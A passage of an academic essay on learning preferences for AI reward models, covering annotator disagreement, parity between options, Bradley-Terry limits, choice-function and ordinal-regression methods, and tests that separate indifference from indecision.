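Some of these causes fit the idea of permissible preferences well. When two people disagree about which recipe for refried beans better imitates the poem "Jabberwocky", neither seems to be making a mistake. But an annotator who misses a false statement has made a mistake. When the prompt is ambiguous, annotators may interpret the task differently. For example, one prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt.

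Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Standard reward models don't capture these disagreements, and score the two responses in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in a pair where annotators agreed. A language model acting as judge also picked a winner in 74 per cent of disputed MultiPref pairs, compared with 73 per cent of pairs where annotators agreed.

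The researchers also tested whether reward models could identify the strongly disputed pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Their best distributional models did better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but still missed much of the disagreement.

Later studies suggest that annotators' own preferences explain less of the disagreement than this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference at all. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Consistency checks can't detect this, because each person may apply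 their own meaning consistently.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the responses they were comparing. Those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often (p = 0.002), which the study interprets as a sign of indecision. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists missing context, ambiguous language and labels chosen to maximise pay as other possible causes of disagreement. It also reports that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks.

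### Permissible orderings as a jury

Hájek and Rabinowicz also use a jury, but each of their jurors represents a permissible ordering rather than a person in a dataset. The larger the share of orderings that rank A above B, the closer A is to being better than B. When the share is just below 100 per cent, Hájek and Rabinowicz call A "almost better" than B.

They illustrate this by asking who was the greater genius. Einstein and Bach are hard to rank. It is easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, and easier still over Schumann, and Einstein was simply a greater genius than Salieri. The share of permissible orderings that favour Einstein would rise along this series, reaching 100 per cent at Salieri.

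Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. Suppose three permissible orderings rank four options, from best to worst, as 3214, 2143 and 1432. Two of the three rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. But all three rank 1 above 4, so 1 is better than 4. With a longer series of options, each of these majorities can be as close to unanimous as we like. With 101 options, for example, each option after the first can rank above the one before it in 99 per cent of orderings, while the first still ranks above the last in all of them.

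A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from those three orderings would rank the options 1234, because they win on average 67, 56, 44 and 33 per cent of their comparisons respectively. This ranking contradicts the two-thirds majority on every neighbouring pair. The model correctly ranks 1 above 4, but nothing in its output shows that 1 is not better than 2.

The simplest version of the measure counts each ordering once, so the result depends on which other options are included. In the running example, with only A and B, there are two permissible orderings, ignoring ties, and A ranks above B in one of them. Adding A+ gives three permissible orderings: B, A+, A; A+, B, A; and A+, A, B. A now ranks above B in only one of the three, though neither option has changed.

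Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow some orderings to count for more than others, depending on how reasonably each balances the relevant considerations. Counting equal ranges of w equally, for instance, would keep A's share at 50 per cent whether or not A+ is included. But Hájek and Rabinowicz choose the weights to fit judgements about which options are better or nearly better, so a developer hoping to learn those judgements from data would need another source for the weights. The number of annotators who hold an ordering may have little to do with how reasonable it is.

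### Why a 70:30 vote does not give the share

Suppose 100 annotators choose between A and B, and 70 choose A. Suppose also that nobody makes a slip and that the developer knows everyone's weight w, which is 0.55 for the 70 who choose A and 0.45 for the other 30. Even then, the share of permissible orderings that favour A depends on which weights are permissible. The table counts equal ranges of w equally.

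| Permissible weights | Share favouring A | Relation | Annotators with a mistaken preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | on a par | 0 |
| 0.44 to 0.64 | 70% | on a par | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | 25% | on a par | 0 |
| 0.52 to 0.6 | 100% | A is better | 30 |
| 0.4 to 0.48 | 0% | B is better | 70 |

The vote matches the share in only one row, and only because I chose the range to make it match. In the last two rows there is no parity, and one group, possibly the majority, is wrong.

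There may also be permissible orderings that no annotator holds. If any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, A and B are on a par, but 100 annotators who all had a weight of 0.55 would vote 100 to 0. Recruiting more annotators from the same population might never reveal the other orderings, because people who share a culture or profession may all settle on similar weights.

Counting distinct orderings instead of people doesn't solve the problem. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that if the jurors all count equally, no two of them can have the same ranking, whereas many annotators can share one. Suppose the 70 annotators rank the options A+, A, B and the 30 rank them B, A+, A, while nobody holds the third permissible ordering, A+, B, A. Then A is ranked above B by 70 per cent of the annotators, in one of the two orderings in the sample, and in one of the three permissible orderings.

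Annotators may also be answering different questions. In the running example, A might be the better-paid job and B the more interesting one. If the developer asks which job is "better", 70 people may take this to mean better paid and 30 more interesting. Even if they all agreed on which job pays more and which is more interesting, the vote would still be 70:30. Chang requires all comparisons to concern the same thing, so such a split can't be used as evidence of parity. The drop in r² to 0.53 had a similar cause, since the raters had followed two different instructions.

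It can be hard to tell whether annotators disagree because they interpreted the question differently or because they weigh the same considerations differently. If both pay and how interesting a job is matter, someone who considers only pay has misunderstood the question, while someone who gives pay slightly more weight may just have a permissible preference. The developer could explain that both matter and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, it probably came from a misunderstanding.

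Finally, everyone may agree that A and B are on a par. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who holds several priorities, each of which has authority for them. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill either 1,000 people or the person's mother. Saving the most people conflicts with protecting one's family, and the person may have no settled answer. If all 100 annotators are in this position but must choose, a small shared leaning could produce a 70:30 vote even though they agree about how the options compare.

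### Disagreement that survives reflection

A defender of the inference can reply that these examples involve careless or uninformed disagreement. Suppose annotators receive the same information, agree on what the question means, hear each other's reasons and have time to reconsider. If they still disagree, ignorance or misunderstanding is less likely to be the reason, and it is more likely that both preferences are permissible.

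Parts of Hájek and Rabinowicz's account support this reply. They expect people to choose differently in typical cases where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. They also describe someone who has a preference but hesitates because someone else could weigh the considerations differently without making a mistake. If the permissible-orderings account is right, we would expect to find informed people who continue to disagree while each recognises that the other need not be making a mistake.

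The strength of persistent disagreement as evidence that two options are on a par depends on how often people also keep disagreeing when there is one right answer. Suppose informed annotators still disagree about 80 per cent of pairs that are on a par and 20 per cent of pairs that are not. A developer who initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a pair was on a par should raise this to about 63 per cent after seeing persistent disagreement. If annotators instead disagree about 60 per cent of pairs that are not on a par, the chance rises only to about 36 per cent. To estimate either rate of disagreement, the developer would need examples already known to be on a par or not, which cannot be identified from choices alone.

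People can also hold on to a mistake after long reflection, especially if it suits their interests or everyone around them shares it. Discussion may remove a permissible preference if a minority gives in to social pressure. Persistent disagreement would also fit the view that "better" is merely vague, and Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that this view can use the same set of orderings.

Agreement after reflection is not strong evidence against parity either. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that people mistake "almost better" for "better" because they easily overlook the few reasonable weightings that favour the other option. If 95 per cent of permissible orderings favour A, a careful group might unanimously but wrongly call A better.

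A more direct approach is to ask annotators whether those who disagree with them are making a mistake. If 70 informed annotators prefer A, 30 prefer B, and nearly all of them say the opposite preference would be reasonable, this is better evidence of parity than the vote alone. But their answers would still not show what share of permissible orderings favours A, which could be 70 per cent or 25 per cent.

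## Models that learn several utility functions at once

One person can hold several rankings too. If someone would accept either A = (8, 4) or B = (4, 8), a learner can explain this with two utility functions that rank them differently. The learner is trying to find the whole set of functions, whereas a posterior over a single utility function contains several only because the learner doesn't know which is right. Learning a set usually requires richer answers than forced comparisons give, such as choices where people can keep more than one option.

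### Learning from accepted subsets

A choice function assigns to each menu of options the subset that a person would accept. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga learn such a function from examples in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023). In their example, a customer named Alice looks at a menu of laptops and keeps the ones she might choose. Under their model, if she rejects a laptop, she strictly prefers some other laptop on the menu, though she needn't say which, and if she keeps two, she finds them incomparable.

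The model gives Alice several utility functions, u₁ to u_d, which might represent speed and weight. She rejects a laptop if another on the menu is better on all of them. The learner sees only the menus and what Alice kept, and works back to the utilities:

1. It gives each utility a Gaussian process prior, under which similar laptops probably have similar utilities.
2. For any candidate utilities, it calculates how probable Alice's choices would be.
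3. It combines the two with Bayes' rule. The exact posterior is intractable, so it uses a Gaussian approximation.
4. To predict what Alice would keep from a new menu, it draws many sets of utilities from the posterior and averages their predictions.

The second step needs a likelihood. Let S be the options Alice keeps and R the ones she rejects, and write x ≫ y if x is better than y on every utility. If Alice makes no slips, the likelihood of one choice is

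$$\prod_{\{x,y\}\subseteq S}\big(1 - I[x \gg y] - I[y \gg x]\big)\;\prod_{z\in R}\Big(1-\prod_{x\in S}\big(1-I[x \gg z]\big)\Big)$$

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first product is 1 only if no accepted option beats another accepted option on every utility. The second is 1 only if each rejected option loses on every utility to something Alice kept. Exactly one subset of each menu meets both conditions. To allow for slips, the model replaces each comparison of utilities with a probability that approaches one half as the two values get closer.

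In one test the options were numbers, and the two utilities of x were cos 2x and −sin 2x. On a menu of 0, 0.5 and 2.36, the options' utilities are (1, 0), (0.54, −0.84) and (0, 1). The second option is rejected because the first beats it on both utilities. No option beats the first or third on both, so the accepted subset is {0, 2.36}. The estimated utilities were more accurate after 150 menus than after 50. They were less accurate with menus of five than with menus of three, because a rejected option could have lost to any of several accepted ones.

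The number of utilities can also be learned from the data. The procedure starts with one utility, adds more, and compares how well each version predicts held-out choices. With 50 menus of three options, the score was −882 for one utility, −34 for two and −42 for three, so the procedure correctly selected two. In five engineering data sets where three measured outputs served as the utilities, it selected three every time.

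They also used these data sets to test how forcing a choice affects accuracy. Each menu had two options. When the outputs conflicted, the choice-function model was given both options as acceptable, while the single-utility models were given one winner, chosen by a coin toss or by a majority of the three outputs. On data about additive manufacturing, the choice-function model was right 90 per cent of the time. A standard single-utility model was right 84 per cent of the time with majority winners and 74 per cent with coin tosses. On one data set, however, the majority version was more accurate than the choice-function model, by 93 per cent to 91. Because no people made these choices, the results show what a model can learn from honest reports of incomparability, but they don't show whether people can supply such reports.

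Even when people report honestly, they can accept two options for different reasons. Alice might keep two laptops because one is faster and the other lighter, or because she doesn't yet know whether she will use the laptop for simulations or for office work. Learning more about her job would settle the second case but perhaps not the first. The 2023 paper by Benavoli and colleagues represents both cases with several utilities. It also assumes that no two options are equally good, so if Alice keeps two laptops because she is indifferent, the model still represents this as a conflict between utilities.

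### Two rules for accepting an option

There are at least two ways to decide which options a person with several utilities would accept. The rule above accepts an option unless some other option is better on every utility. Levi's stricter rule accepts an option only if it is best on at least one utility. If there are no ties, the two rules agree on menus of two options, because an option that isn't worse on every utility must be better on at least one.

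The AI safety paper by Benavoli and colleagues uses the stricter rule in an example with a customer-service worker. The options are again numbers from 1 to 9, but the worker now has two hidden utilities. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, the worker keeps only 6.8, because its utilities (9.47 and 3.05) are both higher than those of 2.8 (7.25 and 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, the worker keeps both, because 5.2 (9.1 and 8.88) is slightly worse than 6.8 on the first utility and much better on the second. From 100 choices among 60 numbers, a robot learns two utility curves that lead to the same choices as the hidden ones. As with a single utility, it cannot learn the exact heights of the hidden curves.

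The likelihood printed for this example keeps the first product from the formula above and replaces the second with

$$\prod_{z\in R}\;\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1-\prod_{x\in S} I[u_i(z) > u_i(x)]\Big)$$

This product is 0 if a rejected option beats every accepted option on at least one utility, so the worker must accept every option that is best on some utility. But an accepted option need not be best on any utility, as long as no other accepted option beats it on all of them.

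The running example shows the difference when the two utilities use w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 and the two compromise options are C = (5.9, 5.9) and D = (6.1, 6.1).

| Menu | Not worse on every utility | Best on some utility | Subsets with a printed likelihood of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A, B | {A, B} |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B | {A, B} and {A, B, C} |
| A, B, D | A, B, D | A, B | {A, B} and {A, B, D} |
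| A, B, C, D | A, B, D | A, B | {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} |

In the last row, the formula allows the person to keep C and reject D, although D is better on both utilities. Neither rule would allow this. The formula also does not give proper probabilities. For fixed utilities, the probabilities of all possible subsets should add up to 1, but here three subsets each get a probability of 1.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives a version of the same formula that allows for errors. In one example, three options have utilities (0.2, −1.5), (−1.5, 0.2) and (−1, −1). Neither of the other options beats the third on both utilities, but the third isn't best on either one. The tutorial calculates a likelihood of about 0.77 for keeping only the first two. The same formula gives about 0.38 for keeping all three, so the likelihoods of these two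 subsets alone add up to more than 1.

For choices without slips, a developer could correct the formula by replacing its first product with

$$\prod_{x\in S}\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{d}\big(1-I[x \text{ is best on } u_i]\big)\Big)$$

This requires each accepted option to be best on at least one utility. Together with the second product, it leaves exactly one possible subset for each menu.

The error may not have affected the customer-service example. The three choices that Benavoli and colleagues list are all from menus of two, where the two rules and the printed likelihood all agree. If the other 97 choices are also from menus of two, the robot would have learned the same curves under either rule and couldn't have learned which rule the worker was following.

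With larger menus, a learner that assumes the wrong rule can infer the wrong utilities. In the tutorial, Alice chooses among cupcakes that differ only in how much butter they contain. Her choices from menus of three were generated by the stricter rule, and both likelihoods were fitted to them. The weaker rule's likelihood produced utility curves that crossed in the wrong place. The printed likelihood for the stricter rule recovered the right curves, so it can still be good enough to find the utilities, but it is less suitable for predicting whether Alice would accept a compromise such as D.

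### Keeping every value function that fits

Robust ordinal regression comes from research on helping people decide between options with several criteria. Earlier methods of this kind asked a person to rank some options and then picked one value function that fitted. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, keep all the functions that fit. They assume that the value of an option is a sum

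$$U(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(g_i(a)\big)$$

where gᵢ(a) is the option's score on criterion i and each uᵢ never falls as the score rises. The person compares some pairs of options, and a function is compatible if it agrees with every comparison. The method then reports two relations:

- a is necessarily preferred to b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every compatible function.
- a is possibly preferred to b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for at least one compatible function.

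Both relations are weak preferences, so they allow ties. Alternative a is necessarily preferred to b if the smallest value of U(a) − U(b) among the compatible functions is at least 0, and possibly preferred if the largest value is at least 0. A computer can find both values by linear programming, without listing the functions.

The necessary relation resembles the definition of "at least as good" in terms of permissible orderings, so two options seem to be on a par when each ranks higher under some of the compatible functions. But the compatible functions can also represent ignorance. Suppose we consider only the weighted sums of the running example, with w anywhere from 0 to 1, and a person makes these comparisons one after another. As before, A+ = (8.5, 4) and B+ = (4, 8.5).

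| New comparison | Weights that still fit | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | either may be ahead |
| (11, 4) over B | above 0.364 | either may be ahead |
| (4, 11) over A | 0.364 to 0.636 | either may be ahead |
| A+ over B | 0.471 to 0.636 | A+ always ahead |
| B+ over A | 0.471 to 0.529 | A+ always ahead |

After the first two comparisons, the set is close to the permissible range of 0.4 to 0.6. The third answer removes every weight that favours B over A+, even though the person may have picked A+ only because they had to choose. If they later pick B over A+, no weight fits all their answers.

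According to Greco and colleagues, such a contradiction may arise because the person made an error, or because their preferences don't fit an additive function, are unstable, or depend on a hidden criterion. The method can then tolerate a limited amount of error or look for the smallest set of comparisons to remove. Under parity, a person can choose A+ on one day and B on another without making an error, but the method would still remove one of the answers or allow for error in them.

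Greco and colleagues expect the necessary and possible relations to converge as the person makes more comparisons, as one would expect if the gap between them reflected ignorance of the person's preferences. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) also defines necessary preference as what holds however the available information is completed. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) considers several functions for a more practical reason, which is to make recommendations that survive small changes to the parameters of one fitted function. Neither reason implies that all the functions are permissible.

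The same calculation could represent parity if a person said that one option is better only when the opposite preference would be a mistake. Suppose the permissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6. The person will say that (10.1, 4) is better than B, because it is ahead whenever w is above about 0.396. They will not say this of (9.9, 4), because B is ahead at w = 0.4. More comparisons bring the compatible set closer to the permissible range but never make it smaller than that range, so A+ and B stay unranked however many questions the person answers.

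A developer looking at an unfinished set can't tell which case applies. The method lets people leave pairs unranked, but an unranked pair adds no constraint, whether the person thought hard about it or never saw it. If the person says they are indifferent between A and B, the method requires U(A) = U(B), which leaves only w = 0.5 and makes A+ better than B.

To record that A and B are on a par, the developer would need a different kind of constraint, one that applies to the whole set and requires some function to rank A higher and another to rank B higher. The programmes that Greco and colleagues solve instead apply each comparison to every function separately.

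### Conflict and indifference within one person

Flanigan and Si also represent one person with several orderings, which they call priorities, but give each priority a weight. To decide between two options, the model adds up the evidence for each side separately. Let Δⱼ be how much priority j favours the first option over the second, and ωⱼ the weight of that priority. Then

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\Delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\Delta_j, 0)$$

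The sum s⁺ + s⁻, the valence, measures how much is at stake for the person's priorities. The difference s⁺ − s⁻, the decisiveness, measures how far the evidence favours the first option. Two thresholds, τᵣ and τ_κ, determine the person's latent state:

- Indifference: the valence is below τᵣ, so no priority gives much reason to choose either option.
- Conflict: the valence is high enough, but the decisiveness is less than τ_κ times the valence in either direction.
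- A preference: the valence is high enough and the evidence clearly favours one side.

A single score can produce a tie both when a person is indifferent and when they are conflicted, because it keeps only the difference between s⁺ and s⁻. Most people would be indifferent to whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but someone choosing between 1,000 strangers and their mother could feel conflicted.

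The next table shows the model applied to the running example. Both weights are 0.5, and scores are divided by 10 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The thresholds are τᵣ = 0.02 and τ_κ = 0.2.

| Pair | s⁺ | s⁻ | Valence | Decisiveness | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | conflict |
| A+ and B | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.025 | conflict |
| A+ and A | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | A+ preferred |
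| A and (8.1, 3.9) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 | indifference |

The model passes the small-improvement test, and the reason becomes clearer if we rewrite the condition for preferring the first option:

$$s^+ - s^- \ge \tau_\kappa\,(s^+ + s^-) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-\tau_\kappa)\,s^+ \ge (1+\tau_\kappa)\,s^-$$

The first option must still win after we lower the weight of every priority in its favour by a fraction τ_κ and raise the weight of every priority against it by the same fraction. These are the least favourable weights within that margin, so the first option also wins or ties under all the others. With equal weights and τ_κ = 0.2, w can vary from 0.4 to 0.6. Apart from the indifference threshold, conflict in this model is therefore the same as disagreement among the permissible weights in the running example. A learner that estimates the priorities' weights and τ_κ would also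 estimate a range of weights.

Those weights are not necessarily the permissible ones, because τ_κ describes how clear the evidence must be before this person can decide. Someone who decides easily has a low threshold and therefore a narrow range, even if many other weights are permissible.

The indifference threshold also affects the small-improvement test, because the model counts small differences, as well as exact equality, as indifference. If τᵣ were 0.25, the model would treat the person as indifferent between A+ and A, although A+ is better on one dimension and no worse on the other. Chang requires an improvement that the person can notice, which here would have to be about ten times as large as the one from A to A+.

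### When the model reduces to Bradley-Terry

Flanigan and Si prove that standard random-utility models, including Bradley-Terry, are a special case of their model. This requires both thresholds to be zero, so the person always leans one way and any hesitation is noise around a difference in scores. It also requires what they call perfect separability, meaning that what a priority favours in one case doesn't depend on what happens in others.

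Some ordinary priorities are not separable. Suppose a rule must allocate two equally valuable goods, one at a time, between two people, Ann and Ben. Someone who cares about equality wants the first good to go to whoever doesn't get the second. If asked about the first good alone, they have no reason to favour either person. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances out like this in every question, no number of such comparisons can reveal its weight.

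The learner can then choose a very bad rule. Suppose the person puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on helping family, and Ann is a relative. Their answers always favour Ann, because only the family priority affects any single question. A learner that assumes separability therefore gives both goods to Ann. By the person's weights, that result is worth 0.1, while one good each would be worth 0.95. Letting the person report conflict wouldn't fix this, because the questions leave out the information that equality depends on.

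### Simulations with reported indecision

Flanigan and Si used separable priorities in their simulations, one for each of five features of a candidate. A learner chose questions expected to be informative, each asking a simulated person to compare two candidates, and estimated the priorities' weights from the answers. Flanigan and Si repeated this for 40 random sets of true weights.

The first experiment simulated people who had to choose even when they were conflicted or indifferent, and who resolved their indecision in one of three ways. Both thresholds were 0.25, and the learner assumed a Bradley-Terry model. The table shows average regret and worst-case regret. Average regret is the value lost in typical decisions, as a share of the available range. Worst-case regret is the largest possible loss in any one decision, as a share of the largest possible range.

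| How people resolved indecision | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Following their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favouring the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. When people followed their most important priority, the learner gave the top feature too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. When they favoured candidates like themselves, it shifted the weights towards their own features in 35 runs. So a learner can make good decisions on average and still misrepresent what a person values.

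People could then report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale that goes up to 2. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 for a learner that discarded the reports and 0.16 for one whose simulated people always gave the forced answers that a Bradley-Terry model predicts. Although the forced answers fitted the learner's assumptions perfectly, they taught it less than answers that included indecision.

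The running example suggests why. If τ_κ is 0.2, a report of conflict between A and B shows that the person's central weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, while an error-free forced choice of A over B shows only that it is at least 0.5.

Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed how quickly the learner found the weights. The learner also did about as well when it wasn't given the thresholds for how easily people became undecided and had to estimate them along with the weights. The forced-answer learner did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

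These results depend on simulated people who report their state accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might save effort by saying they are undecided, and that the benefit could be smaller if the learner didn't choose the questions. The simulations also measure success by how well the learner recovers one central set of weights and makes decisions with it. For someone who treats conflict as parity, the width of the range also matters, and a decision rule based only on the central weights would still rank A+ above B.

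### What pairwise answers leave undetermined

Even if a person correctly reports, for every possible pair, whether one option is better or the two are on a par, their answers do not always identify the set of permissible orderings. In the running example, the set {0.4, 0.6} gives the same answers as the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, show how general this is. They study preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility except completeness, so that some lotteries may be unranked. Such preferences have a set of utility functions U for which

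$$p \succsim q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \;\text{ for every } u \in U$$

Different sets U can represent the same preferences. Two sets do so exactly when they generate the same larger set, which consists of the functions in U, all constant functions, and every function that can be made from these by multiplying by positive numbers, adding and taking limits.

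The utility at w = 0.5 is the average of the utilities at 0.4 and 0.6, so including it changes no comparison. The same is true of every other weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A weight outside that range does change some comparisons. At w = 0.7, for example, A is better than (4, 11), while (4, 11) is better at both 0.4 and 0.6. In general, for any utility outside the larger set, there is a pair of lotteries that every function in U ranks one way and the new utility ranks the other way. Pairwise answers can therefore identify the ends of the range, but not which weights between them are in the set.

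This is why the number of utilities in a fitted model is not the number of permissible orderings. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) looks for the smallest number of value functions that reproduces the necessary preferences and incomparabilities. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, that number is two. The method that adds utilities until predictions stop improving would also gain nothing from a third utility if it were fitted only to pairs.

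A developer might assume that any weight between two permissible weights is also permissible. This seems reasonable when weighing pay against interesting work, since it would be odd to allow weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but not 0.5. It is less obviously reasonable for two moral or religious traditions, because a person might think it permissible to follow either but unprincipled to mix them.

### What larger menus add

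If a person follows Levi's rule, accepting exactly those options that are best at some permissible weight, a menu of three can show whether a weight between the ends is permissible. In a choice among A, B and D, the compromise D is worth 6.1 at every weight. It beats A when w is below 0.525 and B when w is above 0.475, so the person accepts D only if at least one permissible weight lies between those two values. This menu therefore distinguished the whole interval from the set {0.4, 0.6}.

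Other menus test other parts of the range. If A+ replaces A and (6.2, 6.2) replaces D, the person accepts the compromise only if some permissible weight lies between 0.45 and about 0.489. This interval narrows as the compromise moves closer to the point where the other two options tie. With (6.01, 6.01) as the compromise in the original menu, it runs from 0.4975 to 0.5025. Enough menus of this kind could reveal any sizeable gap in the permissible weights.

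A developer can't replace these menus with pairwise answers. Under Levi's rule, a person accepts C = (5.9, 5.9) when the only other option is A or B, but rejects it when all three are available, because C is then not best under any permissible utility function.

The advantage of larger menus depends on the acceptance rule. If people accept every option that no other option beats on every utility, they will keep C, and their answers about pairs determine their choice from any menu, so larger menus add no information about the set. A person who keeps C may also be using the stricter rule with an ordering that rewards balance, such as one that ranks jobs by their weaker score. C would then be best, because its weaker score is 5.9, compared with 4 for A and B. Keeping C is therefore evidence that the assumptions of weighted sums and the stricter rule don't both hold, but it doesn't show which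 is wrong.

Larger menus may not be enough either, unless weighted sums or something similar link the options. They do separate the two classes in Rabinowicz's three-option case, because only x and z are ever best in the first class (xyz, xzy and zyx), and only y and z in the second (yxz, yzx and zxy). But they can't separate the class xyz, yzx and zxy from the class xzy, yxz and zyx, which shares no ordering with it. In both, every pair is on a par and each option is best in one ordering, so a person would accept everything on every menu. A developer could record every accepted subset without error and still not know which class is right.

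## Choice patterns that separate indecision from indifference and error

Someone who sometimes chooses A and sometimes chooses B might be indifferent, indecisive or making mistakes. A person is indecisive between two options if they neither prefer one nor are indifferent between them. Economists have mostly worked on distinguishing these three cases, using several tests, which is a smaller problem than recovering a whole set of orderings.

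These tests detect indecisiveness, which is a fact about the person, so they don't detect parity directly. But the two can have a common source. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, notes that people may fail to rank options because they find several conflicting utility functions reasonable.

### Whether one option can replace the other

If a person is indifferent between A = (8, 4) and B = (4, 8), swapping one for the other should not change any comparison. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, base a test on this idea. A person who strictly prefers neither of two options is indifferent between them if every option they rank strictly above one they also rank strictly above the other, and likewise for options ranked strictly below. Otherwise, they are indecisive.

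In the running example, A+ = (8.5, 4) is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not interchangeable. Once the menu also includes A+, an undecided person who would have accepted either A or B drops A but still accepts B, whereas an indifferent person would drop both.

Dropping only A violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard rule of consistent choice. Under this axiom, a person who accepts B and rejects A when both are available can't accept A from any other menu that includes B. Eliaz and Ok use a weaker rule, which lets a person reject A as long as they accept another option on the menu and never accept A when that option is available. Here, that option is A+.

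Whether A and B count as indifferent depends on which other options the person compares them with. If the only other option were (1, 1), A and B would count as indifferent, because both are better than it. As more options are added, fewer pairs count as indifferent. If every combination of scores were available, only options with identical scores would, because two options worth the same at both w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 must have the same score on each dimension. Mandler (2025) uses the same definition in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* and concludes that once preferences may be incomplete, unranked pairs are common and indifference nearly disappears.

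The label "indifferent" also doesn't establish that a person is indifferent rather than undecided. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that dividing unranked pairs in this way doesn't further restrict which options a person accepts. Someone who can't decide between two options that happen to compare alike with everything else will make the same choices as someone who is indifferent between them.

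### The small-improvement pattern in choice frequencies

Eliaz and Ok's test requires data on every option a person would accept. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) adapts the test to data in which a person picks one option at a time but sometimes picks differently from the same menu. It treats an option as acceptable if the person has some chance of picking it. In one of the paper's examples, the three options x, y and z correspond to B, A+ and A.

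| Menu | Choices in their example | Same menu in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | half each | B and A+ |
| x and z | half each | B and A |
| y and z | always y | A+ and A |
| x, y and z | x and y half each, never z | B, A+ and A |

The small-improvement test can be applied to choice frequencies. A person might choose at random between x and y and between x and z, but always choose y over z. If they chose at random only when indifferent, they would be indifferent between x and y and between x and z, and therefore between y and z, so they would not always choose y. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that it is much more reasonable to see this person as indecisive between x and each of the other options, and sure that y is better than z.

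They define two kinds of random choice. Choices are induced by indifference if some complete ranking, with ties allowed, makes the options with a positive chance of being picked exactly the best ones on each menu. Choices are induced by lack of strict preference if some ranking, which may be incomplete, makes them exactly the options that nothing else on the menu beats. They prove that the second definition holds when the choices meet two conditions:

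- If a person sometimes picks an option from a large menu, they sometimes pick it from every smaller menu that contains it.
- If an option sometimes wins in a pair against each of the options that the person sometimes picks from a menu, they sometimes pick it from that menu too.

The ranking is then unique, given Eliaz and Ok's way of separating indifference from indecisiveness. One option is strictly better than another if the person always picks it from the pair. The exact percentages don't matter, so if people choose A+ over B 64.7 per cent of the time, as they do when w varies evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the result is the same as for an even split.

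### Slips and compromises

The test checks only whether a probability is positive, which makes it simple but fragile. In another of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, a person picks x over y 99 per cent of the time, and the choices still count as induced by indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that this person prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood. They describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and set aside mistakes and fluctuating tastes as separate causes of random choice.

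Ignoring mistakes can lead to wrong conclusions from real data. Suppose someone who has always chosen A+ over A slips once and picks A. Every option in every pair then has a positive chance of being chosen, and if they also slip once in the menu of three, their choices count as induced by indifference rather than indecision. Indifference can also be mistaken for indecision, because a finite sample can't establish that a probability is zero. Even if someone chooses A+ 20 times out of 20, the data are compatible with a chance of up to about 14 per cent of picking A, at the usual 95 per cent level.

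Under the Bradley-Terry model, every pair of options meets the test for indifference, because each option has a nonzero chance of being chosen over any other. Applied literally, the test would classify a person who fits that model as indifferent between (11, 4) and (1, 1). A developer would instead need to check whether a probability is close enough to zero, using a threshold that depends on how often people choose by mistake.

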